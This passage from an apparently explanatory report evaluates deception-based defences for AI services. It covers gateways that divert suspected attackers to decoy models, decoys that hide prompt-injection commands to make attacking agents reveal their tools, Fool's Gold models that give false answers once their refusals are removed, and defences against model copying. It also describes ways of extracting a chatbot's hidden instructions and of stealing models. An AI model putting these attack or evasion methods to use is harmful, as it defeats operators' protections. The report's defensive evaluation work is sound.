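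| Images | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Legitimate images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 69.5% | 54.0% | 14.1% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 56.3% | 50.5% | 37.8% |

The figures are consistent with each other if about half the test images were adversarial. Accuracy is then the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of legitimate images passed. For the digits, this is (54.0% + 85.9%)/2, or about 70%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate on such a test, so 56.3% on the photographs is poor.

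The results for individual attacks on the photographs are worse. For two attacks, the detector flagged legitimate images more often than adversarial ones, so reversing its output would have been more accurate. It flagged 18.9% of adversarial images and 76.6% of legitimate ones for the attack that looks for the smallest change to an image, and 30.7% and 70.1% respectively for the attack that limits how many features it alters.

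At least one entry for the digits seems to be a misprint. It lists 97.5% of the smallest-change attacks caught, 56.5% of legitimate images flagged and an accuracy of 45.0%. These three figures are consistent only if nearly all the test images were legitimate. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and legitimate images, a catch rate of 46.5% would produce the listed accuracy.

Abdou and colleagues describe the last step of their method as deploying the model and "punishing adversaries". If 1% of the images sent to the digit classifier were adversarial, it would raise about 26 false alarms for every attack it caught. That many false alarms might be tolerable if each alarm is only logged, but not if it closes an account.

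Training on altered data also lowers accuracy. The paper reports that the digit classifier lost only 12% of its accuracy when the defender altered and mislabelled 90% of the training images. The detection results come from training with 30% of the images altered, where the loss was probably small. For the photographs, the paper plots a gradual decline but gives no figure. An evaluation should measure accuracy and detection on the same trained model. Otherwise, a defender could quote the accuracy of a model with a weak watermark and the detection rate of a model with a strong one.

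### How many customers does a gateway divert?

Jin tested HoneyRoute's gateway on several sets of legitimate requests, with very different results.

| Legitimate requests | Number | Flagged or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Production requests sent during a flooding attack | 100 | 7% |
| Requests in the main detection test | 42 | 14% |
| Requests in a larger detection test | about 500 | about 25% |
| Questions about defensive security | 30 | 30%, or 3.3% after a correction |

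The two middle rates follow from the published recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of flagged requests that were attacks). In the main test, the gateway caught 56 of 61 attacks, a recall of 91.8%. Its precision was 90.3%, so it flagged 62 requests, six of them legitimate. In the larger test, it caught about 588 of 600 attacks with a precision of 82.0%, which implies about 129 false positives. A language model wrote the legitimate requests for that test, so the 25% rate may not apply to real customers.

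Jin's abstract also gives a false-positive rate of 0 at 95% recall. This figure can't come from the same scores and threshold rule as the main test, because lowering a threshold to catch more attacks never reduces the number of false positives. It may come from the separate classifiers for each kind of attack.

Even the lowest of these rates has a large effect when attacks are rare. Let $m$ be the share of requests that are malicious, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of diverted requests that are legitimate is

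$$\frac{(1-m)f}{(1-m)f+mr}$$

Suppose the gateway receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. With a recall of 91.8%, it diverts about 92 of these. If it also diverts 7% of the 9,900 legitimate requests, or 693, about 88% of the diverted requests come from legitimate users. The table shows how this share changes with the other two rates.

| Malicious share of all requests | 1% of legitimate requests diverted | 7% diverted | 14% diverted |
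|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 52% | 88% | 94% |
| 10% | 9% | 41% | 58% |

The example takes its recall and false-positive rate from two different tests. The test that produced the 91.8% recall had a false-positive rate of 14%, so 94% may be a fairer estimate of the share of diverted requests that are legitimate. If 1% of traffic is malicious, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.9% for at least half of the diverted requests to be attacks.

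False positives also reduce the value of what the defender learns. Most of the recorded "attacks" would be customers' conversations, which is also a privacy problem. Unless someone checks the labels before retraining, the gateway could learn to treat customers' habits as signs of an attack.

Jin tested whether HoneyRoute's profiles of attackers could link a reworded request to the attack campaign it came from. When choosing among 30 campaigns, the system's first choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. With 150 campaigns, it was right about 25% of the time. But every test request came from a campaign on file, whereas in service the system would also receive customers' requests. It therefore needs to be able to answer "no match", and a test should measure how often it wrongly links a customer to an attacker.

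A long conversation gives the gateway more chances to make a mistake. If each legitimate message had an independent 7% chance of being diverted, a customer who sent ten would have a 52% chance of being diverted at least once. In Jin's test of 30 harmless conversations written by a language model, the rule for single messages flagged 73%. After Jin raised the threshold and added a rule for rising suspicion, the gateway flagged two of 25 new conversations and still caught all 35 attacks. Evaluations should therefore report the false-positive rate per conversation and per customer as well as per message.

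An average error rate also hides which users are misrouted. The gateway at first misrouted nine of 30 legitimate security questions, such as how to harden a firewall for web applications. Jin then trained a small extra classifier, on 37 similar questions and 40 attacks, that could cancel a diversion when the suspicion score was borderline, between 0.5 and 0.8. With this addition, the gateway misrouted one of 30 questions and caught as many attacks as before. This is a real improvement, but with only 30 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Attackers might also learn to phrase requests as defensive questions, so after adding such a classifier, the defender should repeat the tests with attacks disguised this way.

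In the larger test, the gateway also wrongly flagged 43 harmless technical questions in Chinese, while Llama Guard 4, a public safety model, handled the Chinese requests well. An overall false-positive rate might look acceptable even if speakers of one language receive decoy answers every day.

Once the gateway is in service, reviewers can estimate the share of diverted requests that come from legitimate customers by labelling a random sample. If 176 of 200 are legitimate, the estimate is 88%, with a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points. Missed attacks are much harder to find, since in the example above reviewers would have to read more than 1,100 undiverted requests, on average, to find one. They can measure recall with less work by planting known attacks in the traffic.

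### What a wrong diversion costs

The gateway delays all users, including those it doesn't divert. The median delay was 38 milliseconds and the maximum was 78, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. Jin also tried a full-sized safety model, which made no mistakes on the main test set but took 14.8 seconds per request. Speed is a good argument for the small gateway, but it must be weighed against the extra customers the gateway diverts.

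The harm to a diverted customer depends on which decoy replies. The replica's answers matched the production model's in meaning about 93% of the time, so at a false-positive rate of 7%, roughly 0.5% of all legitimate requests would get an answer with a different meaning. Those answers wouldn't always be worse, and some of the differences would also occur between two runs of the production model. The library of prepared replies could do much more harm, because a customer with a real problem may get an answer that doesn't address it.

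Bait adds false information, such as a fake credential. A customer who receives one might paste it into their own software, triggering the alarm and strengthening the defender's mistaken suspicion. In the fidelity test, more than a third of innocent requests triggered the selective bait. In a second sample, from a different day, 11 of 43 did. The rate could be higher among customers whom the gateway diverts, because a high suspicion score can trigger both the diversion and the bait.

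Because of these harms, the defender should give suspicious but ambiguous requests a useful answer without bait, and provide a support channel whose staff can check whether the gateway diverted a customer. The defender should also decide beforehand what happens when someone uses a planted credential, since automatic punishment would fall hardest on people the first classifier had already misjudged.

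### Does the real service carry less load?

Jin's flooding test consisted of 150 attack requests and 100 legitimate ones, with eight requests running at a time. The gateway diverted every attack request, and the production model's token use fell by 97.8%, from 708,077 without the gateway to 15,351 with it.

That percentage depends mainly on the mix of requests. The gateway diverted seven legitimate requests by mistake, leaving the production model with 93, which averaged about 165 tokens each. The attack requests were much longer and made up almost all the original load. If an attack accounted for half of a service's token use, even perfect diversion could reduce the production model's token use by only half.

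The count also leaves out the decoy's own work. Let $q$ be the diverted share of the workload, $c_M$ and $c_D$ the costs of handling a unit of work on the production model and on the decoy, and $c_G$ the gateway's cost per unit of total work. Jin's cost model can be written as

$$c = (1-q)c_M + qc_D + c_G$$

The system saves money only if $q(c_M-c_D)$ is greater than $c_G$. For prepared replies, $c_D$ is close to zero. Jin assumes that the replica is also much cheaper than the production model, but in this experiment the replica was slightly larger. Running such a replica moves the load elsewhere without obviously reducing it.

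The median response time for legitimate requests rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, even though the production model had far less work to do. The gateway's 38-millisecond delay is too short to explain the increase. Jin ran all the experiments on one machine with eight graphics processors, so the decoy may have slowed the production model by using the same hardware. The difference could also be ordinary variation.

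A better test would compare four conditions: normal traffic, a flood with no defence, a flood that the gateway refuses, and a flood that the gateway sends to the decoy. It would measure customers' waiting times and the total computation, including the decoy's, in each condition. Refusing the flood would probably save at least as much computation as answering it. The decoy would then be worth using only if attackers who receive answers take longer to change tactics than attackers who receive refusals. Jin's test didn't measure this.

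### What Fool's Gold does to ordinary users

People who use a Fool's Gold model without tampering with it should notice no difference. Russinovich compared each defended model with its original on refusals, school mathematics, general knowledge and harmless requests. Seven of the eight defended models refused at least 99.7% of harmful requests. The eighth, GLM-4.5-Air, refused 91.2%, compared with 93.1% before the defence. Mathematics scores ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 4 points higher than the originals, and any changes in general-knowledge scores were small enough to be due to chance.

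The defended models denied users slightly more of what they asked for in harmless requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, their denial scores rose by 0.006 to 0.092, within the preset limit of 0.10, but the 95% interval for two models extended above that limit.

General tests may miss the damage this training is most likely to cause. The defence trains a model to state false quantities, temperatures and steps, but in many general tests the model only has to recognise the right answer. Russinovich therefore also used 1,200 harmless questions about laboratory protocols, with the answer choices removed, and recorded whether each wrong answer contained a specific false value or an admission of uncertainty.

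Across the seven models tested this way, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points when the models had not been tampered with, depending on how many answers Russinovich sampled. The result was worse for gpt-oss-20b, which gave specific wrong values 4 to 5 percentage points more often than its original version. A laboratory worker can look elsewhere if the model's answer is "I don't know", but has no reason to doubt a precise number stated with confidence. Tests for side effects should therefore use harmless questions as close as possible to the decoy's subject.

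### Innocent users of modified copies

Tampering with a model doesn't prove that someone intends to build a weapon. Some people remove refusals because they find them annoying, and share the result. Russinovich notes that modified versions of nearly every popular open model appear within days of its release. Someone may download one without knowing what the modification did, or use an app built on one without knowing that the model was modified.

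For these people, the defence replaces a model that refuses with one that may confidently give false answers. After tampering, the share of harmless laboratory questions answered correctly was an average of 2.9 percentage points lower with the defence than without it. On gpt-oss-20b, it was 9.8 points lower, and the share answered with specific wrong values was 6.2 points higher.

The false answers also spread beyond the chemical and biological requests used in training. On harmful requests on other subjects, 84% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers had fatal flaws by the study's corrected measure, compared with 21% for the undefended model. Russinovich counts this as wider protection, which it is against attackers. But a tampered model can't distinguish attackers from people who have a good reason to ask about a dangerous procedure, such as avoiding an accident.

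A procedure that fails isn't necessarily safe. A wrong quantity or temperature could cause an accident that the correct procedure would have avoided, and could harm neighbours as well as the attacker. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Among 1,408 decoy answers written for training, the figure was 8.8%, ranging from 5.8% to 11.9% across models.

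The gap is probably wider per request, because undefended models give fewer flawed answers. But their correct answers pose the danger that the defence is meant to prevent, so the audit can't show whether Fool's Gold reduces harm overall. It does show that an expert needs to check both whether an answer is wrong and what would happen if someone followed it. The developer should also remove training examples that add danger. Russinovich used such a filter when training only one model, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

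Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and says that a release would need a signal of the model's origin and a notice in its documentation warning that tampered versions may give false answers. Someone who uploads a modified copy under a new name can leave out the notice, so people who use that copy may not see the warning. Before relying on notices, a developer could check how many modified copies of earlier models kept the original documentation.

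### Protecting a model from being copied

Some decoys aim to spoil attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Here the benefit is damage to the copy, and the harm is any loss of quality for customers. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, express the conflict in one formula. The defender chooses a deployed model $d$ to maximise

$$U(f,d) - \lambda\,U(s,f)$$

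where $f$ is the original, $s$ is the attacker's copy and $U$ measures how closely two models agree. The first term is measured on customers' inputs and the second on the attacker's. The number $\lambda$ sets how much agreement for customers the defender will give up to make the copy worse. Because $\lambda$ is a choice, a tester should report both terms rather than only their difference.

If the defender can't tell attackers from customers, every customer receives the altered model. *DistillGuard* (2026) argues that defenders usually can't, because a request sent to copy a model looks the same to the provider as a legitimate one. It adds that developers have deployed such defences without systematic evidence that the protection justifies the harm to customers.

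In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) accept that the two kinds of request look alike. Their defence for image classifiers replaces the final layer, which turns an image's features into a probability for each class. The defender first trains a practice copy on the classifier's answers, as a thief would, and then searches for a small square pattern that makes the practice copy choose one particular class. Next, the defender adjusts the new layer so that its ordinary answers stay the same but training on its exact probabilities makes a copy vulnerable to that pattern. After 30 rounds of these steps, any copy trained on the probabilities should inherit the weakness, even though the thief's images never contain the pattern.

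Across four image datasets and five copying methods, each with 30,000 queries, the pattern made the copies choose the intended class for 57% to 92% of images. Copies of undefended classifiers put fewer than 2% of marked images from other classes into that class, compared with more than half for copies of defended ones, so the pattern can serve as evidence of theft.

The stolen copies still worked well on ordinary images. On small colour photographs, one attack produced a copy with 82.28% accuracy, compared with 82.96% without the defence. Wang and colleagues conclude from results like these that HoneypotNet doesn't harm the model's usefulness, but these accuracies were measured on the thief's copy, not on the service that customers use. The paper shows the protected classifier's own accuracy only in a plot for one of the four datasets.

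The real service may also acquire the weakness. When the pattern was larger than six pixels square, the protected classifier abruptly became more susceptible to it, so anyone who discovered the pattern could use it against the defender. The defender also cannot trigger the weakness in a copy that the thief keeps private. HoneypotNet is better described as a way to prove theft, and sometimes to disrupt a public copy, than as a way to make copying unprofitable.

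### Knowledge Trap

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the attacker's queries instead. Their defence, Knowledge Trap, targets attackers who pick names and terms out of each answer and ask about those next. When a session looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence mentioning an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to its answers. If the attacker asks about that topic, the reply mentions three more of the same kind. For each subject, Dai and Dong built a network of 1,500 topics that are real but useless for the tasks the attacker wants the copy to perform.

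In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on answers from a protected GPT-4.1, with a limit of 500 queries. Averaged over five sets of medical, financial and legal questions, the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. The table compares its accuracy with the results for HoneypotNet.

| Defence and test | Original's accuracy | Copy without defence | Copy with defence |
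|---|---|---|---|
| HoneypotNet, small colour photographs | 91.6% before the defence | 83.0% | 82.3%, but the pattern controls it 59% of the time |
| HoneypotNet, photographs of 256 kinds of object | 77.1% before the defence | 73.3% | 69.0%, but the pattern controls it 79% of the time |
| Knowledge Trap, medical questions | 78.0% | 58.3% | 50.1% |
| Knowledge Trap, financial questions | 71.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
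| Knowledge Trap, legal questions | 69.8% | 52.4% | 46.1% |

GPT-4.1 keeps its accuracy under Knowledge Trap because customers receive unaltered answers unless the detector flags them. Dai and Dong also tried HoneypotNet, which reduced the copy's agreement by 1.6 points and lowered accuracy for legitimate users by about 1.5%. HoneypotNet replaces an image classifier's final layer, and GPT-4.1's weights aren't public, so they must have adapted the method. Their result may not apply to the original version.

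For a buyer or a defender, the number of extra queries an attacker needs may matter more than the lost accuracy. On the medical questions, a copy of the undefended model reached 62.3% agreement with 500 queries, while a copy of the defended model reached only 57.2% with 1,000. The attacker would need more than twice as many queries to get the same result. The comparison should also include the copy's score before any training, because a fall of eight points could be most of what the attacker gained or only a small part of it.

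The detector flagged none of 8,242 harmless questions, but these were exam questions that it scored one at a time, and its suspicion grows during a session. With the published settings, the score is

$$s = 0.20 + 0.15L + 0.15K + \min\left(0.35,\ \frac{0.7n}{500}\right)$$

where $L$ is 1 if the question has at least eight tokens, $K$ is 1 if it contains a word such as "explain" or "which", and $n$ is the number of questions so far. The detector flags the session when $s$ exceeds 0.6. An ordinary long question that contains "explain" would cross that line from about the 72nd question onwards. The 500 is the attacker's total budget, which a defender would have to guess. If the defender guessed 200, the same customer would cross the line at about the 29th question.

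The formula also conflicts with the reported results. Its maximum is 0.85, but the attackers' average score was 0.86. Under the formula, an attacker could not score above 0.6 before about the 72nd query, yet Dai and Dong report that the trap activated at the fifth. If $K$ can be larger than 1, the attackers' scores become possible, but the calculation meant to protect customers no longer holds. The claim that users are not harmed therefore needs a new test with the deployed detector and long sessions from real customers.

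A customer flagged by mistake would not get a false answer about an obsolete theory, since the network contains only facts. But the sentence that introduces the topic is less reliable. One prepared wording says the mechanism under discussion "shares similarities with" the obscure topic, even though the defence chooses the topic for its links to other bait rather than its relevance. In a medical answer, that invented similarity could mislead a student.

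### Damage to copies when attackers adapt

Knowledge Trap works much less well on attackers who don't follow the bait. Agreement on medical questions fell by 7.8 points for attackers who asked about terms from earlier answers, 4.4 points for those who chose from a fixed pool of questions, and 0.9 points for those who sent questions like those of ordinary users. Splitting 500 queries across 20 sessions reduced the effect to 1.1 points. With five repetitions each, neither the 0.9-point nor the 1.1-point fall is clearly different from zero.

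Other defences do more damage to copies but may also harm customers more. In a comparison in *LymphNode* (2026), two methods that distort an image classifier's outputs reduced a copy's accuracy from 85.24% to 45.66% and 48.25% after 50,000 queries. The comparison applied the distortion to every query, treating every user as an attacker, so the methods did not have to identify attackers. The copies also continued to improve as the attacker bought more queries, so a result at one budget is a poor guide to results against an attacker with a larger budget.

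Attackers can also get more from the same answers by giving the most valuable examples more weight in training. Allouah (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested defences against copies trained this way. On mathematics problems, the copies recovered substantially more ability than ordinary tests had suggested. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which copies models that grade other models' answers, found that a defence meant to spoil copying changed accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.007 on one model.

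*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes this field as at an early stage and proposes threat models for evaluating its defences. For a decoy against copying, the threat model should describe how the attacker chooses queries and how many accounts they have. The tester can then plot the copy's accuracy against the number of queries, with and without the decoy, and measure the quality of the answers customers receive at the same settings.

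## Weighing the three criteria and deciding whether to deploy

After these tests, a defender may have a dozen conflicting results. Changes that improve a decoy on one criterion often make it worse on another, so the defender has to decide which losses are acceptable.

### Fidelity and traceability in HoneyRoute

Jin compared HoneyRoute's decoys by their fidelity on innocent requests and their traceability, measured as the share of attacker interactions that left either bait in the reply or a record of the session.

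| Decoy | Fidelity | Traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Selective bait | 0.89 | 0.83 to 1.0 |
| Bait in every answer | 0.08 | 1.0 |

In these results, the replica does at least as well on both scales as the two versions with bait, so the comparison gives no reason to use bait. Jin describes the results as a frontier, meaning that a gain on one scale means a loss on the other, but that holds only between the two versions with bait. A defender who wants bait needs a reason from outside the table. One such reason is that a planted credential can expose an attacker who tries it on another system weeks later, whereas a session record ends when the attacker leaves.

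The traceability figures also don't show whether the trace identified anyone, and this is true even of a score of 1.0. The replica scores 1.0 by definition, because the server records everything. For selective bait, the lower figure comes from 25 of 30 attacks (95% interval 66% to 93%), and the higher one from 12 of 12 probes that asked the model to repeat a random string.

The two scales were also measured on different people's requests. Selective bait scored 0.89 for fidelity partly because 61% of the innocent requests received no bait. Attackers received bait at least 83% of the time, so they probably saw a less faithful decoy than the score suggests. A tester who wants to know how much bait reduces fidelity for attackers should measure both scales on attacks.

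The defender can adjust how suspicious a request must look before it triggers bait. When Jin raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, the share of innocent requests that exceeded it fell from 22.3% to 6.7%, but the share of attacks that exceeded it also fell, from 88% to 65%. Another rule added bait whenever a request resembled a probe, and 19.3% of innocent requests matched that rule regardless of the threshold. To bait fewer than 19.3% of innocent requests, the defender would have to rewrite that rule.

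### Longer sessions or fewer detections

*Honeyval* tested decoys that had a goal beyond imitating the application. One set of instructions told the decoy to assure suspected attackers that the application was completely secure. Another told it to try prompt injection by hiding commands in its replies, so that an attacking AI agent would reveal its tools and the organisation behind it.

| Average over all agents and decoy models | Imitate only | Insist on security | Try prompt injection |
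|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | 78.5 | 101.9 | 49.1 |
| Decoys detected | 24% | 45% | 50% |
| Functional tests passed | 84% | 84% | 62% |
| Agent's cost divided by decoy's cost | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Insisting on security made sessions 30% longer and nearly doubled detection. The real applications and the agents' instructions stayed the same, so the agents' false-positive rate should not have changed, and their advantage should have risen by the same 21 points as detection. The functional tests did not reveal this. Over 100 attacks, the defender would receive about 2,300 more requests, but agents would identify the decoy in 45 attacks instead of 24. A defender who wants to waste attackers' time might accept that, but one who needs attackers to believe what they find should not.

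Prompt injection had the best cost ratio and the worst results on everything else. The clearest case is the Gemini 3 Flash decoy against the simple Gemini agent, where sessions shrank from 57 requests to fewer than two and detection rose from 15% to 66%. With so few requests to answer, the decoy cost little to run, and the cost ratio improved from 0.55 to 1.5. The decoy had apparently gone from costing more than the attack to costing less.

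The average effects also don't hold for every pairing of agent and decoy model. The instruction to insist on security lengthened sessions in 16 of the 20 pairings and raised detection in 19. In the one pairing where detection fell, a Gemini 2.5 Flash decoy against the simple Claude agent, it dropped from 11% to 6% while sessions grew from 70 to 112 requests. With 80 runs of each version, the drop could be due to chance, so a defender who expects that kind of attacker should repeat the test before rejecting the instruction.

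### How a single score can hide a failure

It is tempting to combine conflicting results into one number. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, do this for a chatbot defence that adds harmless but leading questions to the chatbot's safe replies, to draw out people with harmful aims. Their Honeypot Utility Score combines two ratings from judge models. $A$ is 0 if the user follows the bait and 1 if they ignore or distrust it. $F$ is 0 if the reply is safe and 1 if someone could use it directly to cause harm. Both are therefore better when low. The score is their harmonic mean:

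$$\text{HUS}=\frac{2AF}{A+F}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so when high numbers are good, one bad result pulls the score down. *WebCompass* (2026), which grades websites built by language models, uses one so that strength in some areas can't make up for complete failure in others. But when low numbers are good, one excellent result makes the score look good even if the other result is terrible.

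| Decoy | $A$ | $F$ | Honeypot Utility Score (low is good) | Harmonic mean of $1-A$ and $1-F$ (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' reported results | 0.0818 | 0.0750 | 0.078 | 0.92 |
| Lures well but gives fully dangerous answers | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Gives safe answers but lures nobody | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0 |

The two invented decoys in the table are useless or worse, yet both get a better Honeypot Utility Score than the real decoy. Subtracting each rating from 1 before combining them puts the decoys in a sensible order. Wu and colleagues reported the two ratings but not the combined score, so the flaw didn't distort their published results.

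Wu and colleagues also report a defence efficacy rate, which is the share of all requests that the system handles correctly, counting both blocked attacks and accepted legitimate requests. The results table gives 98.05% for their system and 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences, but the dataset contained no legitimate requests, so a system that blocked every request would have scored 100%. They call the paper "a very simple preprint" and promise fuller experiments.

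Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, propose a more careful combined measure, the Deception Exchange Rate:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_iB_i}{C}$$

$B_i$ is the effort that attacker $i$ uses up, $w_i$ is how much that attacker matters to the defender, and $C$ is the defender's total cost, including computing, staff time and risk. Effort is a weighted average of time spent, commands sent, repeat visits and the complexity of uploaded files, each divided by its maximum. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues say that the rate can rank designs under fixed weights but has no absolute threshold for success. So far they have measured only the defender's costs. In their prototype, handling simple commands without a language model and improving the prompts cut the cost per session by about 63%.

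The ranking of two decoys can depend on which other designs are in the comparison. Suppose decoys X and Y cost the same, and time and commands count equally. X holds attackers for 60 minutes and receives 20 commands, while Y holds them for 30 minutes and receives 50. Dividing each measure by its highest value and averaging the results gives X an effort score of 0.70 and Y 0.75. If a third decoy then receives 200 commands in ten minutes, the maximum for commands rises from 50 to 200, and the scores become 0.55 for X and 0.38 for Y. X now ranks above Y, although neither decoy changed. Fixing the maxima before the experiment prevents this.

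*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) uses the term compensability for the question of whether a gain in one place should be allowed to make up for a loss in another. It argues that the answer depends on how people will use the result. The choice of formula can't settle it. Longer sessions can reasonably make up for higher computing costs but not for dangerous answers to customers, so a score that adds session length and safety together is the wrong measure.

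### Separate pass marks

The alternative is to set a limit for each result that matters and require the decoy to meet them all. Russinovich did this for Fool's Gold, and set the rules before making the measurements they governed. The table shows the four main requirements and the results for two of the eight models.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with fatal flaws after tampering | At least 40% | 20% | 65% |
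| Harmful requests refused before tampering | At least 85% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Rise in denial score on harmless requests | At most 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Fall in mathematics score | At most 2 points | 1-point rise | 1-point fall |

Qwen3.5-9B met the three requirements that protect ordinary users, but it failed overall because its answers after tampering were wrong only 6.6 percentage points more often than the undefended model's. Averaging the four results could have hidden that the defence barely worked.

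A fourth round of training on the 122-billion-parameter model raised its denial score by 0.118, above the limit of 0.10, so Russinovich used the version from the third round.

That version and Qwen3.8-27B both passed at 0.085, but their 95% intervals ran from 0.059 to 0.111 and from 0.058 to 0.112, respectively. Russinovich acknowledges that both passed on the estimate alone. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends a stricter rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. For each critical kind of error, the upper limit of the uncertainty has to fall below the pass mark. With a one-sided 95% limit, the two models' upper limits would be about 0.107 and 0.108, so neither would pass.

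A pass mark can also be too low. After tampering, the undefended gpt-oss-20b gave answers with fatal flaws 45% of the time, so it would have met the 40% requirement. Requiring a minimum improvement over the undefended model would avoid this. The defence raised that model's rate by 27 percentage points, with an interval of 12 to 43. If the lower end of the interval must meet the requirement, the defence would pass at 10 points but not at 20.

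Pass marks protect only against the failures they cover. Russinovich reported how well attackers could recover a correct procedure by combining many answers, but set no pass mark for this attack. Qwen3.5-27B therefore passed even though the attack succeeded for most of the requests. The defender should list the ways the decoy could fail before choosing what to measure, and set a pass mark for any failure serious enough to prevent deployment.

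Requiring a decoy to pass every test makes it hard for a bad decoy to pass by luck. If each test wrongly passes 5% of the decoys that should fail it, a decoy that should fail at least one test has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But this requirement also makes good decoys fail more often. If a good decoy has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five ($0.8^5$). To give it an 80% chance overall, the tester needs samples large enough to give it about a 96% chance on each test.

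### Which results should count most?

Researchers disagree about which measurements show that a decoy works. Bridges and colleagues sort the measures for language-model honeypots into four groups: believability, fidelity, attacker costs and intelligence gained, and defender costs. They treat the last two groups as the "primary indicators" of success and the first two as helping to explain why a honeypot fails to keep attackers engaged. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues go further and argue that defenders should judge deception by the costs it imposes, not by realism or detection. By contrast, Russinovich treats indistinguishability as a requirement, as do Abdou and colleagues.

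Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear.

| Purpose | Main evidence of success | When the attacker's suspicion matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | The attacker touches the decoy | If it keeps them from touching the decoy |
| Use up the attacker's resources | The attacker's costs compared with the defender's | If it makes them leave |
| Study attack methods | New techniques in the record | If they hide or fake their methods |
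| Deter attackers | Attackers give up | It helps |
| Spoil the answers a stolen or tampered model gives | Wrong answers that the attacker accepts | If they can tell which answers are wrong |

Bridges and colleagues' priorities suit a network honeypot that wastes automated attackers' time or records their methods. The defender can observe both results directly, and no legitimate user has a reason to visit. If sessions end early, a fidelity test can help the defender find out why. But a defender who is already wasting as much of the attackers' time as planned doesn't need to improve fidelity for its own sake.

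These priorities don't work for Fool's Gold, because the developer will never see how long an attacker stayed or what they spent. The developer has to rely on tests of whether the answers are wrong and whether attackers can tell. HoneyModels also depends on concealment, since attackers who recognise the watermark may never trigger its alarm.

Bridges and colleagues measure the burden on the defender in tokens, delays and hardware, which makes sense when only attackers reach the decoy. A chatbot gateway also diverts customers to it, so the scheme needs a separate limit on that harm. Before deployment, the defender has no record of how real attackers behave, so trials and fidelity tests have to count for more than they will later.

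Deterrence shows why believability can't be a goal in every case. In Cantelli-Forti and colleagues' model, an attack stays attractive while

$$p\,q\,V > C_A$$

where $V$ is what the target is worth to the attacker, $p$ is their estimate of the chance of reaching it, $q$ is how far they trust that what they reach is genuine and useful, and $C_A$ is the cost of the attack. Suppose the target is worth $20,000 to the attacker, the chance of reaching it is 10%, and the attack costs $1,200. If $q$ is 0.9, the expected return is $1,800 and the attacker continues. If rumours of decoys lower $q$ to 0.5, the return falls to $1,000 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. A defender who wants to deter attackers gains from that doubt, while one who wants to study them loses the session.

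Believability and fidelity can serve as diagnostics when the defender can directly observe whether the decoy succeeds. When success depends on the attacker's belief and the defender can't observe the outcome, both measures need minimum passing scores.

### An acceptance report for an invented decoy

Suppose a software company's support chatbot sometimes reveals its hidden instructions under persistent attack, and a permanent fix is months away. The company builds a gateway that diverts suspicious conversations to a replica with fake hidden instructions. The company settles the following points before testing.

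| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the real instructions from attackers and learn which techniques they use |
| Alternative | A gateway that refuses the same conversations |
| Original | A private copy of the production model, with the same settings and the same weakness |
| Attacker | An AI agent that has a week of saved answers from the real service and knows the decoy's design, but not the fake instructions or the gateway's thresholds |
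| Observation budget | 200 requests per session |
| Rule | Deploy only if the whole 90% interval for every measurement meets its pass mark |

The tester connects the agent to the decoy 300 times and to the original 300 times. The agent flags 54 of the decoy sessions and 36 of the original sessions. It reports the fake instructions as genuine in 213 decoy sessions and the real ones as genuine in 231 original sessions. The tester then sends 400 attacks through the complete system to see how often the real instructions leak. Another 200 attacks are answered by the decoy and 200 with refusals, to compare how many techniques are recorded in each case. Finally, the gateway scores 4,000 legitimate conversations.

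| Measurement | Result | 90% interval | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's advantage | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 | Between −0.15 and 0.15 | Pass |
| Shortfall in instructions accepted as genuine, compared with the original | 6 points | 0 to 12 points | Below 15 points | Pass |
| Attacks that obtain the real instructions | 2.8% (11 of 400) | 1.5% to 4.5% | Below 5% | Pass |
| Extra techniques recorded per attack, compared with refusing | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.2 | Above 1 | Pass |
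| Legitimate conversations diverted | 0.35% (14 of 4,000) | 0.21% to 0.55% | Below 0.5% | Fail |

The running cost of $2,100 a month is within the $3,000 budget. The report also includes the replica's fidelity (94%, compared with 96% when the original is tested against itself), but no pass mark for it. The company can observe directly whether the agent notices the decoy and accepts the instructions, so it would use the fidelity results only to find out what to fix.

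The company decides not to deploy yet. Its estimate of the rate of diverted customers is below the limit, but the true rate could be above it. At 200,000 legitimate conversations a month, the estimate means 700 diverted conversations and the limit allows 1,000, but the upper end of the interval means about 1,100, and the four passes don't reduce that number.

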